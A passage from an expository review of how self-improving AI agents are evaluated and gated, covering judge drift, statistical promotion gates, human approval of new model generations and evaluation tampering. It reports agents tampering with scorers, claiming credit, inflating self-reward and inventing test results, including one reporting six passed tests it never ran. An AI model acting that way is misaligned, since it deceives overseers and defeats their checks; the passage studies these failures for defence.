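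The rate at which a model approves its own answers can exceed its accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong, so more accurate models can overrate their answers by less. When Zhou let a model reason step by step, its starting accuracy was 84% and the gap was only about 9 percentage points.

Zhou also found a remedy that needs no labels during training. A judge told to recompute each answer still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, but a judge that had to commit to its own answer before using the model's accepted about 1%. This works only if the judge can usually solve the problem itself. The equivalent for a research paper is unclear, because a paper has no single answer to compare.

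Some methods use no judge and instead reward a model for confidence, or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that every such method they tested first improved performance and then reduced it. These rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to answer, which helps only if those answers are usually right. If 60% of its attempts give 12 and 40% give 15, training pushes it towards 12 even when the correct answer is 15. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove for a simplified model that encouraging all answers equally can keep 15 among the attempts but can't make it more common than 12. He, Zuo and colleagues did find that training on small datasets could avoid collapse.

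A self-generated or model-generated reward doesn't always drift. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge calibrated in advance gave an average reward 4 to 6 points below the model's true accuracy throughout 100 training steps. But 100 steps may be too few to see a collapse, since Rentschler and Roberts's model also did well at first. Accurate judgement may also not be enough for improvement. *S3Gym* (2026) reports that agents judged their own steps less reliably when the outcome depended on hidden rules or an opponent's strategy, and that agents with accurate judgement still had to turn it into better strategies.

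Developers have started to add anchors to learned judges. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that simulates the environments agents work in, raised its reward during training by praising its own output, so its developers tied part of the reward to a rule-based check that the judge's biases can't affect.

### Telling a better agent from a kinder judge

When the agent and the evaluator both change, a higher score could come from either change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends saving earlier versions of the agent and scoring them again with different versions of the evaluator. Suppose the old agent scored 60% with the old evaluator, and the new agent scores 60% with the new one. If the old agent scores only 45% with the new evaluator, the evaluator has become stricter, and the new agent is 15 points better by the new evaluator's standard.

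*Who Drifted* (2026) describes a way to monitor the judge continuously by mixing human-labelled cases into its work. Since these cases never change, any lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's anchor could also reveal changes in the judge, but only those that affect how it scores the anchor's cases. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a supposedly frozen evaluator could change during an epoch if the provider updates the underlying model.

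### Letting agents choose the next parent

An evaluator's scores affect a self-modifying system only through the rule that uses them. In the HyperAgents experiment with editable parent selection, the most recently added agent chose the parents for the next round, whatever its own score, as long as the agent was valid. Making parent selection editable showed no significant benefit.

The agents' selection rules grew complicated. The rules added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some raised the weight on exploration by 40% when scores stopped varying much. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that this complexity made the rules too sensitive to work reliably.

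That design doesn't prevent a new agent from favouring its own descendants, even if the evaluator scores every agent correctly. A challenger in the Red Queen Gödel Machine has to pass the anchor test before it can influence the scores. HyperAgents had no comparable test for selection rules, and it isn't obvious what such a test would measure, since the value of a selection rule appears only many generations later.

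### How much of the evaluator is inside the loop

The Red Queen Gödel Machine can rewrite an evaluator's instructions, tools and code. It can't change the anchor's labels, the rule for replacing evaluators, the timing of epochs or the program that records the scores. The meta-agent never sees the validation results. The search can therefore improve the evaluator, but a fixed outside test still determines which evaluator it uses.

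This is useful when people have labelled examples of good judgement but no direct test of good work. However, like any fixed test, the anchor can saturate, and a long search can overfit to its 100 papers. Iacob and colleagues accept that a good anchor confines evaluators to its own standard, and that evaluators can drift if the anchor is weak or biased. Further gains then have to come from added objectives like the adversarial pool, which people designed.

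The writers and provers are less protected because they have no anchor of their own. Their scores are comparable only within an epoch, so Iacob and colleagues used outside panels to compare the final agents. Every reviewer and grader on those panels ran on GPT-5.5, the same model the writers and provers ran on. Zhou's results show that convincing errors can fool even models from different families, so agreement among four differently instructed copies of one model is weak evidence of quality. No human expert assessed the papers or proofs. The writers have clearly become better at persuading GPT-5.5 and may also have become better at research writing.

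Moving the rest of the evaluator inside the loop would let the system edit the anchor. A lenient reviewer could then score well by relabelling rejected papers as accepted, much as H59 added its name to EURISKO's discoveries.

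## Admit each change only through a gate the system does not control

Software companies usually treat new code as a release candidate. It goes into the product only after passing a fixed set of tests, and the company keeps the old version in case the new one fails. A self-modifying agent can work the same way. It may propose any edit to itself, but the edit takes effect only if it passes a promotion gate, a rule the agent does not control. Searches like the Darwin Gödel Machine already score their agents with an outside test. Gate designers add that the new version must outscore the old one by more than luck could easily explain.

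### The parts of a gated design

In the full design, the proposer works on a copy of the agent in a sandbox and can't write to the live version. A separate process holds the tests, runs each candidate and writes the logs. It divides the tasks into three sets. The proposer may study the search tasks, the gate uses the selection tasks to judge candidates, and no one opens the sealed tasks until they want an independent estimate of progress. A fixed rule promotes or rejects each candidate, and the process stores every version so that it can restore an earlier one.

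| Part | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Edits to the live agent or the test files, such as the GenProg mutant's deletion of its targets | Exploits of a flaw in the tests, such as the sorting program that returns an empty list |
| Separate process for tests and logs | False records, such as H59's credit claims or a line that saves a score of 1.0 | Outputs that mislead a scorer that is working as written |
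| Three sets of tasks | Edits that only memorise the search tasks | Flaws that all three sets share, and slow overfitting to the selection tasks |
| Fixed promotion rule | An agent that lowers its own threshold | Lucky candidates, if the rule ignores noise |
| Stored versions | Permanent loss of a working agent | Harm that nobody notices, and effects outside the sandbox |

*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with several of these parts. One agent does the tasks, and another proposes changes to its harness but may not change a fixed kernel of code. A deterministic program handles the sampling, scoring and statistics. It first checks that the evaluation ran properly, so that a crashed sandbox doesn't count against the candidate. It then checks that the new code ran, that the candidate's lead over its parent is statistically significant, and that its average score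 is higher. The program doesn't use the final test tasks in these decisions.

But the proposing agent studies failures on the same training tasks that supply the sample for the checks, so HarnessBank has no separate selection set. Its significance test also passes about 2.5% of useless candidates, so two or three out of 100 would get through.

*Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks, does use three sets. It also rejects any edit that names a particular task or benchmark. It kept only four edits in 32 rounds. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) uses a separate model to find edits that copy failed questions and their answers into the harness. Such checks catch crude memorisation, but they don't show whether a candidate that passes is better or only lucky.

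### Why "keep it if it scores higher" fails

Suppose the current version and a new one both have a true accuracy of 50%, and each attempts 50 tasks with independent results. They get the same score about 8% of the time. Neither has an advantage, so the new version scores higher in half of the remaining cases:

(1 − 0.08) / 2 = 0.46

A rule that keeps whichever version scores higher will accept a useless edit 46% of the time. It has about a 38% chance of accepting an edit that lowers true accuracy to 48%, and about a one-in-three chance of rejecting one that raises it to 55%.

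Most loops reuse the same selection tasks in every round, which causes a further problem. The best of many scores is partly luck, and new versions then have to beat that score. If the current version got 31 of the 50 tasks right by luck, a new version with a true accuracy of 55% would beat it only about one time in eight. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, call this possible effect lock-in. It makes the loop more cautious about replacing the current version, even though that version may have won by chance.

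Real agents seem to be at least as hard to judge. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 candidate "skills", which are written instructions for an agent, on tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench. Comparing two skills by a single run of each picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no more often than a coin toss would. Skills that made the agent worse were 30.5% of the pool and 62.1% of those accepted, although the uncertainty is wide enough that selection may have been no worse than random. In a second pool, choosing the best of 100 skills for each task would have raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points more than luck could explain, so the proposer had found useful changes that the usual selection rules couldn't identify.

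### Testing a candidate by betting on it

The gate can test a candidate with a statistical method that remains valid however often it checks the results. The method starts with a paired comparison, in which the candidate and the current version attempt the same tasks and the gate counts only the tasks that exactly one of them solves. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the probability that it solved any given one of these tasks is at most one half.

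The gate then bets imaginary money on the candidate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of its current wealth on each disagreement:

after a win: wealth × (1 + λ)

after a loss: wealth × (1 − λ)

With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the candidate is useless, the average multiplier is at most ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1, so the wealth does not grow on average, however long the betting continues.

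Ville's inequality turns this fact into an error rate. For any α between 0 and 1, a useless candidate satisfies

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose α = 0.05, so the target is 20, and the gate stops betting when the wealth reaches it. If the wealth reaches 20 with probability p when the candidate is useless, the average final wealth is at least 20p, because wealth is never negative. But that average can't exceed the starting wealth of 1, so p is at most 1/20. A gate that accepts a candidate only when the wealth reaches 20 will therefore accept a useless one at most 5% of the time.

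Here is a run in which the candidate wins twice, loses once and then wins eight times:

| Disagreement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | win | win | loss | win | win | win | win | win | win | win | win |
| Wealth | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 8.5 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

The wealth is just under 20 after the tenth disagreement and above 20 after the eleventh, so the gate accepts the candidate. Without the loss, eight wins would have been enough.

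An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of tasks was fixed in advance. If the gate checked such a test after every task and stopped at the first good result, useless candidates would pass more often than the stated error rate. Statisticians call the betting test anytime-valid because the gate can check it after every task without this problem. The gate can also save money by stopping early when a candidate is clearly better.

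The test may still reject good candidates. With λ = 0.5, the wealth usually shrinks unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of disagreements, so the gate will probably reject a candidate that wins 60%, even though it is a real improvement. Smaller bets can detect smaller advantages but need more tasks. A gate can also split its starting wealth among several values of λ, as long as the split is fixed before any results come in.

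### Sharing an error budget over unlimited edits

Limiting the chance of accepting a useless edit to 5% per decision doesn't protect a long run. If the gate tests 100 useless edits at that rate, it will accept five on average and almost certainly at least one. To keep the chance of accepting any useless edit during the whole run to at most δ, the gate has to divide δ among all the edits it may ever test, without knowing how many there will be.

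One way is to allow the kth test an error rate of

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These rates add up to exactly δ, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so each subtracted term cancels the next one added. The chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most δ even if the run never ends.

| Test | Error rate allowed, for δ = 0.05 | Wealth needed | Straight wins needed at λ = 0.5 |
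|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 120 | 12 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 19 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 202,000 | 31 |

The required wealth rises steeply, but the number of wins needed to reach it rises slowly because each win multiplies the wealth. Rejected candidates also use up part of the budget. If the agent could restart the count or hide failed attempts, the limit would no longer hold, so the agent must have no control over the count.

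### PACE and later tests of acceptance rules

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applied the betting test to agents that rewrite their own prompts. The agents were small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used school mathematics problems. It used 40 problems to decide which edits to keep, and another 120 only to check those decisions afterwards.

In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would bring a large, known improvement. Greedy acceptance, which keeps any edit that scores higher, made at least three changes per run. Of these changes, 30–42% brought no improvement on the checking problems, and 10–33% made the agent worse. PACE accepted only the one real improvement in every run. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods gained 57 percentage points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained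 74 points and greedy acceptance 54, but the greedy results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

In another experiment, the agents answered with some randomness and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them brought no improvement. The smallest model lost about 5 points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one change per run.

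These results show what greedy acceptance can do on a small, noisy set of tasks, but they are weaker evidence of how well the betting test would work elsewhere. PACE accepted only five edits per model in the main experiment, and an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did just as well. The improvement was also unusually easy to detect. When ZayxShawn planted a milder instruction, PACE gained 14 of the 18 available points, while greedy acceptance gained all 18 but also accepted some false improvements.

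PACE also limits the error of each decision, not of the whole run. Even this guarantee assumes that the gate tests one fixed candidate on fresh problems. Hu and Tang point out that choosing the best of several candidates before the test, or reusing problems in later rounds, invalidates it. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the effect of reuse over a whole run is an empirical question.

Hu and Tang studied that question with Qwen2.5 models that rewrote their own instructions. They fixed the study's design in advance and compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules: a standard paired test, a rule based on earlier pilot runs, and a rule that chose a candidate on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half. They did not test PACE. None of the stricter rules produced better agents overall. With 16 selection tasks, the paired test missed 7 and 12 points of real improvement in two settings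 with large gains available. The harm from greedy acceptance seen in their early runs also did not reappear.

A loop can therefore accept many useless edits and still end up with a good agent, if it also finds a few large improvements. Greedy acceptance harms the agent less than it distorts the loop's estimate of its own progress, which in these runs was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection tasks. Hu and Tang correct this by scoring the starting and current versions on 64 tasks that the loop never uses for selection. This removes the average bias, although a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points. The correction uses the sealed set sparingly and doesn't require a stricter gate.

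### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combines the betting test with a budget for the whole run. Its framework replaces the formal proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with statistical evidence that a change improves a stated measure.

The system may use any method to propose and screen changes. Before the real test, it freezes the candidate, the current version, the scoring rule and the way it samples tasks, and reserves α_k from the budget. It then collects new paired results and installs the candidate only if the evidence reaches the required level. The evaluator, test data, acceptance code and budget records are in a protected layer that candidates can't change.

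If every test is valid given everything that came before it, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every change the system accepts improves the measure. This result is weaker than Schmidhuber's, which compares a switch with everything the machine might do instead over its remaining lifetime. It also doesn't guarantee that the system will accept any changes.

The protection can be expensive. For one simple version of the test, Wu and colleagues show that a candidate with a true gain of μ passes with probability at least 1 − β if the number of paired tasks n satisfies

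n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α_k) + √ln(1/β))²

An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain requires about 8,100 tasks on the first test and 13,100 on the tenth. Running the candidate on 8,100 tasks would cost about $47,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate of about $350 for 60 tasks. A more efficient test would need fewer tasks, but halving the gain to be detected would still quadruple the number.

In simulations, the budget for the whole run brought little practical benefit over a 5% limit on each test. One simulation tuned a numerical integration program over 40 rounds. Accepting changes after a short screening let in at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no such errors and ended with a slightly better program (77.7% of problems solved, against 75.8%), but used about nine times as many comparisons. A 5% limit on each test also produced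 no errors and used fewer comparisons than the Statistical Gödel Machine. In other simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from about 4% to 0.2%, but almost all the errors it prevented were changes with no effect, and the final agents were worse because the gate had rejected more good changes.

Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on an image classifier. The system first proposed a lower learning rate, which raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 paired test images, and the gate accepted the new network. The system then proposed another change that had gained 0.4 points in development. On the test images, only the new network was right in 401 cases and only the old one in 405, so the gate rejected the change. This shows that the procedure can be carried out, but two decisions are too few to estimate its error rate over a long run. Wu and colleagues no longer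 count several of their earlier results as certified improvements, because the plotted evidence did not support that claim.

### Certificates in a coding agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes SEA, which puts a similar gate inside a larger agent. The language model stays fixed, but the system can change its harness and a small component that chooses among strategies. Each round produces a certificate that records the decision, the evidence and the share of the error budget used, so an auditor can later reconstruct the run.

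SEA's budget lasts for an unlimited number of edits and falls more slowly than the one above:

α_k = δ / [3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)]

This leaves about six times as much for the thousandth edit. Replacing the constant 3.39 with 2 would overspend the budget by 69% with no visible sign of failure.

SEA also separates the tests that guide the agent from those that measure it. The agent writes its own tests from a bug's description and uses them to improve its fix. The official tests run only on the finished fix. This is sensible because an agent's own tests may contain the same mistaken assumption as its code, as *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns.

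With GPT-5.5 as the underlying model, the full system solved 34 of 52 coding tasks, and a control with the same scaffolding but no self-improvement solved 29. Sengupta had switched the gate off because each of its rounds took about 90 minutes, so this result is not evidence for the gate. When he ran the gate alone, it accepted no edits, and the agent solved 36 tasks. That agent was effectively the same as the control, so the 7-task difference between them must have come from chance, and it is larger than the 5-task improvement credited to the full system.

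Sengupta does not claim to have proved the combined system safe. Each statistical method is valid under its own assumptions, but an agent that changes its own future data may violate them. SEA is meant to correct for this by subtracting a penalty for how much an edit shifts the distribution of results. The size of that penalty depends on a constant the designers have to choose.

### How verification limits improvement

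Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, ask how far a gated loop can improve. They separate the tasks on which the current agent fails from those on which it succeeds, because an edit that repairs failures may break something else. Let Z be the failure rate, L the contribution to the average score from repaired failures, and δ_R the largest average change that the gate allows on tasks the agent already solves. Then

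total gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ_R

Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks and an edit repairs a fifth of those failures, so L is 0.06. If δ_R is 0.05, the edit could lose up to 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 on the other tasks, so it improves the average score by at least 0.025. The Two-Gate rule estimates these quantities and accepts an edit only if the gain is still positive after allowing for measurement error. Under the theory's assumptions, the guaranteed gains of successive edits add up, even though each edit influences what the agent proposes next.

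The same rule can't accept any change once the agent's success rate reaches a ceiling. Fixing every failure can gain at most Z, but the rule subtracts the largest loss the edit is allowed to cause elsewhere, whether or not that loss occurs. With this allowed loss, δ_R, at 0.05 and a total measurement error of 0.03, the ceiling is about 92%. Beyond that, the rule rejects even an edit that repairs every failure and breaks nothing. Cai and colleagues offer another rule that subtracts the candidate's measured losses instead, so it can accept changes beyond the ceiling. However, it needs more test runs as the average score approaches the maximum. If u is the gap between the two and the failure rate stays fixed, the number of runs needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/u.

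In an experiment on data-science programming problems, Cai and colleagues generated 96 candidates with each of three methods. On additional tasks, 26–39% of the candidates appeared to meet a target for useful improvement. The gate, which used 48 validation tasks for each decision, accepted only 2 of the 288. Further runs confirmed that one rejected candidate improved the average score on the additional tasks by at least 5.6 points. A gated loop can therefore stop improving while its proposer still produces good candidates, because the gate has too little evidence to accept them.

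### The gate certifies only the metric

All these guarantees apply only to the measured score. A version that makes the scorer record a success for every task will win every disagreement, so the betting test will accept it after eight disagreements, or after 31 on the hundredth test. The gate will therefore accept this false improvement faster than most real ones.

A stricter gate can raise the share of accepted edits that tamper. Suppose 1,000 proposals include 100 small improvements, each with a 5% chance of passing, and 10 edits that tamper successfully and always pass. If almost no useless edits pass, the gate will accept about 5 honest improvements and all 10 tampering edits, so about two thirds of the accepted edits will be tampering. This assumes the edits can alter the score, which the protected layer is meant to prevent.

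Exploits that don't alter the evaluator are harder to exclude. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains that self-improvement methods had achieved on 12 benchmarks. Adding one sentence to the original agent's instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence often told the agent to use the one answer format that the scorer accepted. After the researchers fixed the scoring, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A statistical gate would probably have accepted the original gains because they were large and repeatable.

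The metric may also leave out something important. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes candidates that still do their tasks well but have gained wider access to tools or become less likely to refuse harmful requests. A score based only on completed tasks will not show either change.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't repair a badly specified objective, contaminated test data or a changed evaluator, and ZayxShawn says much the same of PACE. They propose using statistics to guard against changes that pass by luck and access controls to guard against tampering. This division is reasonable, but the error budget then doesn't include the chance that the access controls fail. A certificate issued under one evaluator also doesn't authorise a switch to another, so a loop that replaces its evaluators needs a separate argument for each replacement.

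The proposed remedy for incomplete metrics is to measure more. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends running the old and new versions on a fixed set of behavioural tests, then restricting or reviewing any candidate that has gained access or lost a safeguard. The tests should run again after later edits, since small changes can accumulate. But the tests cover only behaviour that someone thought to include. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) acknowledges that side effects can escape its gate, which replays at most five past sessions and two protected cases.

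Cai and colleagues suggest allowing for the gap between the score and what users want. If the two differ by at most 3 points for any version, a measured gain of more than 6 points must include some real improvement. This works when the metric's errors are small and known, but it fails when the system tampers with the metric, because tampering can make the gap as wide as the scale allows.

Another approach is to test the verifier before relying on it. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) scores a verifier by how closely its verdicts match those of a trusted reference, and checks whether the system can undo a change without new approval. A person must approve each change unless the verifier scores high enough and the change is reversible.

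## Have people approve each new generation

Another view is that when a system helps build its successor, a person should have to approve the new version before it replaces the old one, however good the automatic evaluator is. Tests and statistical gates still do most of the checking, but the person examines the results before deciding.

The main argument for having people approve each generation is that they can notice when the metric itself is wrong, which a gate defined on the proxy score can't detect. They can draw on knowledge from outside the score, as Lenat did when he investigated H59 and as Zeng and colleagues did when they examined the largest benchmark gains.

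A second automatic check can catch such a fault, but usually only if somebody anticipated that fault. A language model told to look for anything odd is a closer substitute for a person, although models often miss the same problems as each other, as in Zhou's experiments.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model access to its own 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems, and a Python workspace that blocked all training tools. In each session, the model could run code up to 200 times and run itself up to 20 times, for instance to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems.

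Under the first protocol, the model alone decided whether to submit its edit. Under the second, the surrounding software first tested the edit on reserved problems that the model couldn't read, but the model still made the final decision. It submitted three edits in eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 held-out problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and another raised it by 4.0 points. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains can't be added together.

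Three smaller models from the same family did much worse. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit. The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights, solved nothing in its own tests and withdrew. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its held-out accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested its edits only on problems that the original model failed, so those tests could hardly show the damage. This is a good reason not to let a model choose its own tests, but an ordinary automatic gate would have caught the fault without a human reviewer.

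The best edit raised one setting, the time-step bias, by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer. A reviewer can read that change in seconds but can't tell from it how the model will behave. In the tests, fewer answers ran past the limit of 16,384 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes). An answer counted as correct only if the model finished its reasoning within that limit. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered, so stopping such loops is a real improvement. But the score could also rise because the edited model cuts useful reasoning short, and a reviewer would want to know how much of the gain came from each.

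One edit from the first protocol gained 7.3 points on practice problems with a 4,096-token limit, but only 1.1 points on new problems with the longer limit. The model had used some of those practice problems to find the edit, which probably explains part of the difference. The longer limit may explain the rest, since it leaves fewer unfinished answers for the edit to correct.

In a second task, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model, which then solved none of the problems. The model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also capped values in 19 other matrices. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers capped only the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0%. A gate that compared the repaired copy with the damaged one would have accepted the whole repair,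 but a reviewer who asked why the other 19 matrices were changed could have found a much better repair.

Fan and colleagues, quoted in The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), call for a safety evaluation of every self-made model and for a person to confirm it before use. Their experiments measured accuracy and whether answers finished, so they don't show how well such approval would work.

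A reviewer also can't rely on the model's own account of an edit. In *Self-WSP* (2026), another study of models that edit their own weights, many of the explanations attached to accepted edits were empty, described the wrong part of the network or had nothing to do with weights. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) leaves acceptance to automatic grading on 500 problems hidden from the model, but stores every accepted edit as a program that a person can later inspect or undo.

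### Waits and reviews at the AI companies

At the companies that build the largest models, many people and many AI agents work on each new generation. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, finds that AI already automates significant parts of AI research. Several leading developers report that AI writes most of their new code. But no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, so people apparently still make the biggest decisions.

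It is much less clear how much AI speeds up the work. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody, from the leading developers to the main hardware vendors, systematically reports how much of the research is automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the law to make developers wait before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. This is one of five principles for legislation in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Häggström (2026) quotes the main passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has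 also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

A waiting period gives people time to find problems, but it isn't an approval, because it ends on a set date even if nobody has looked at the model. The decision would have to come from Amodei's other principles, which include mandatory risk assessments, independent tests and government power to block unsafe models.

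OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research, internal use and external release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. The review before internal use probably matters most for self-improvement. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of the policy, explains that once a model is in internal use, staff can give it access to code repositories, internal infrastructure and more of the internet. A model with that access could help build its successor long before its own public release, so a review only before release would come too late.

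OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that companies should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these will eventually be safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk used in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job that runs agents must already be linked to an approved safety case. A central service checks that each job is still authorised before the model can produce more output, so withdrawing authorisation stops the job.

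### Whether reviewers can keep up

Human approval becomes a formality if the reviewers have too little time. Suppose a new generation contains 1,000 code changes and a careful review takes an hour per change. Twenty-five people can do this in a 40-hour week. If AI agents then produce 5,000 changes in the same time, the same team has 12 minutes for each. The team could review only the changes that look important, but then the value of its approval depends heavily on the person or system that selects them.

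Anthropic says Claude writes around 80% of the company's codebase. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they can't check AI agents' work in time. He thinks a good measure of human oversight is how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is.

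That measure also helps to judge the proposed waits. Suppose a new model has a hidden fault, people use the model for other work during the wait, and the chance of noticing the fault is the same every day. If half of such faults come to light within h days, the chance of noticing one during a wait of t days is

1 − 0.5^(t/h)

| Time in which people notice half of faults | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
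|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 30 days | 28% | 75% | 88% |
| 180 days | 5% | 21% | 29% |

A 14-day wait therefore helps catch obvious faults but does little to catch subtle ones. The calculation tends to overstate the benefit of waiting, because a fault that appears only when a model does AI research may not show up while the model is barred from that work.

Supporters of human approval can reply that if reviewers can't keep up, the loop should slow down until they can. That answers the problem of pace, but it delays each new generation.

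### Delay and regulatory capture

The most prominent critic of Amodei's plan is David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks calls it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but businesses that use many small custom models cannot. Quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he compares testing and approval before release to the queue at a driving-licence office and predicts that such a process would let China win.

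The cost objection is weaker against the waiting period than against approval of every model, because the wait would cover only significantly more capable frontier models, and developers could keep using the previous model for research in the meantime. But that scope would leave out models like the one Fan and colleagues studied, which is free to download and whose most successful sessions took a few hours on a single graphics processor. A law that required approval for every self-edited model would also cover the small custom models that Sacks wants to protect, and it would be very hard to enforce.

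Sacks objects to government approval, but not to companies slowing down by themselves. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead, because they lead the field and need nobody's permission. His objection therefore doesn't count against a company's internal reviews. Those reviews have a different weakness, because the company judging the model also wants to use it. Competition adds to the pressure, and Häggström reads Amodei as unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless rivals do the same.

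Häggström himself thinks the 14-day wait is far too short, and would prefer the companies to stop. He calculates that if AI passes beyond human control after six more generations, six such waits would delay that by only 84 days. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about 12 to 18 months.

### What a reviewer would need to see

For a small self-edit, a reviewer would need the edit itself, samples of the model's answers before and after it, and a record of the attempts that failed. The test results should come from problems the model didn't choose and from a program it can't change. For edits like those of Fan and colleagues, the reviewer would also need scores at several token limits and tests of behaviour the edit wasn't meant to affect, such as refusing harmful requests.

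A reviewer would need to know much more to approve a new generation at a large company. They would need the figures that Sarma and colleagues find missing, which would show how much the old model shaped the new one. They would also need to know whether the old model wrote any of the tests that the new one passed. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have insider-level access to code, data and models, and that an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. The reviewer would therefore need the agents' activity logs as well as the new model's test scores.

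Someone also has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a response to Amodei, the blogger thezvi supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. Direct access for outside evaluators makes gaming harder. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four outside organisations access to resources such as unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

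Critics quoted in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. This is a serious gap if human review is meant to catch problems the metrics miss, because the staff who work with a model every day are likely to notice them first.

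Such a review also takes time. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether models have tried to do so in tests or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Four months is longer than the wait Amodei proposes, so a review this thorough would have to begin during the model's training.

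## How often do self-improving agents tamper with their own evaluation?

Researchers have reported tampering rates from under 1% to over 80%, largely because they counted different things under different conditions. If agents rarely tamper with their evaluation, a fixed outside test and occasional inspection may be enough protection. Frequent tampering would require stronger barriers in the self-improvement loop and rechecking many published gains.

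### A perfect score in two edits

The best-documented case comes from the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tended to invent tool results when its input grew very long. It wrote out a command and a plausible result as ordinary text instead of running the command. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none of them.

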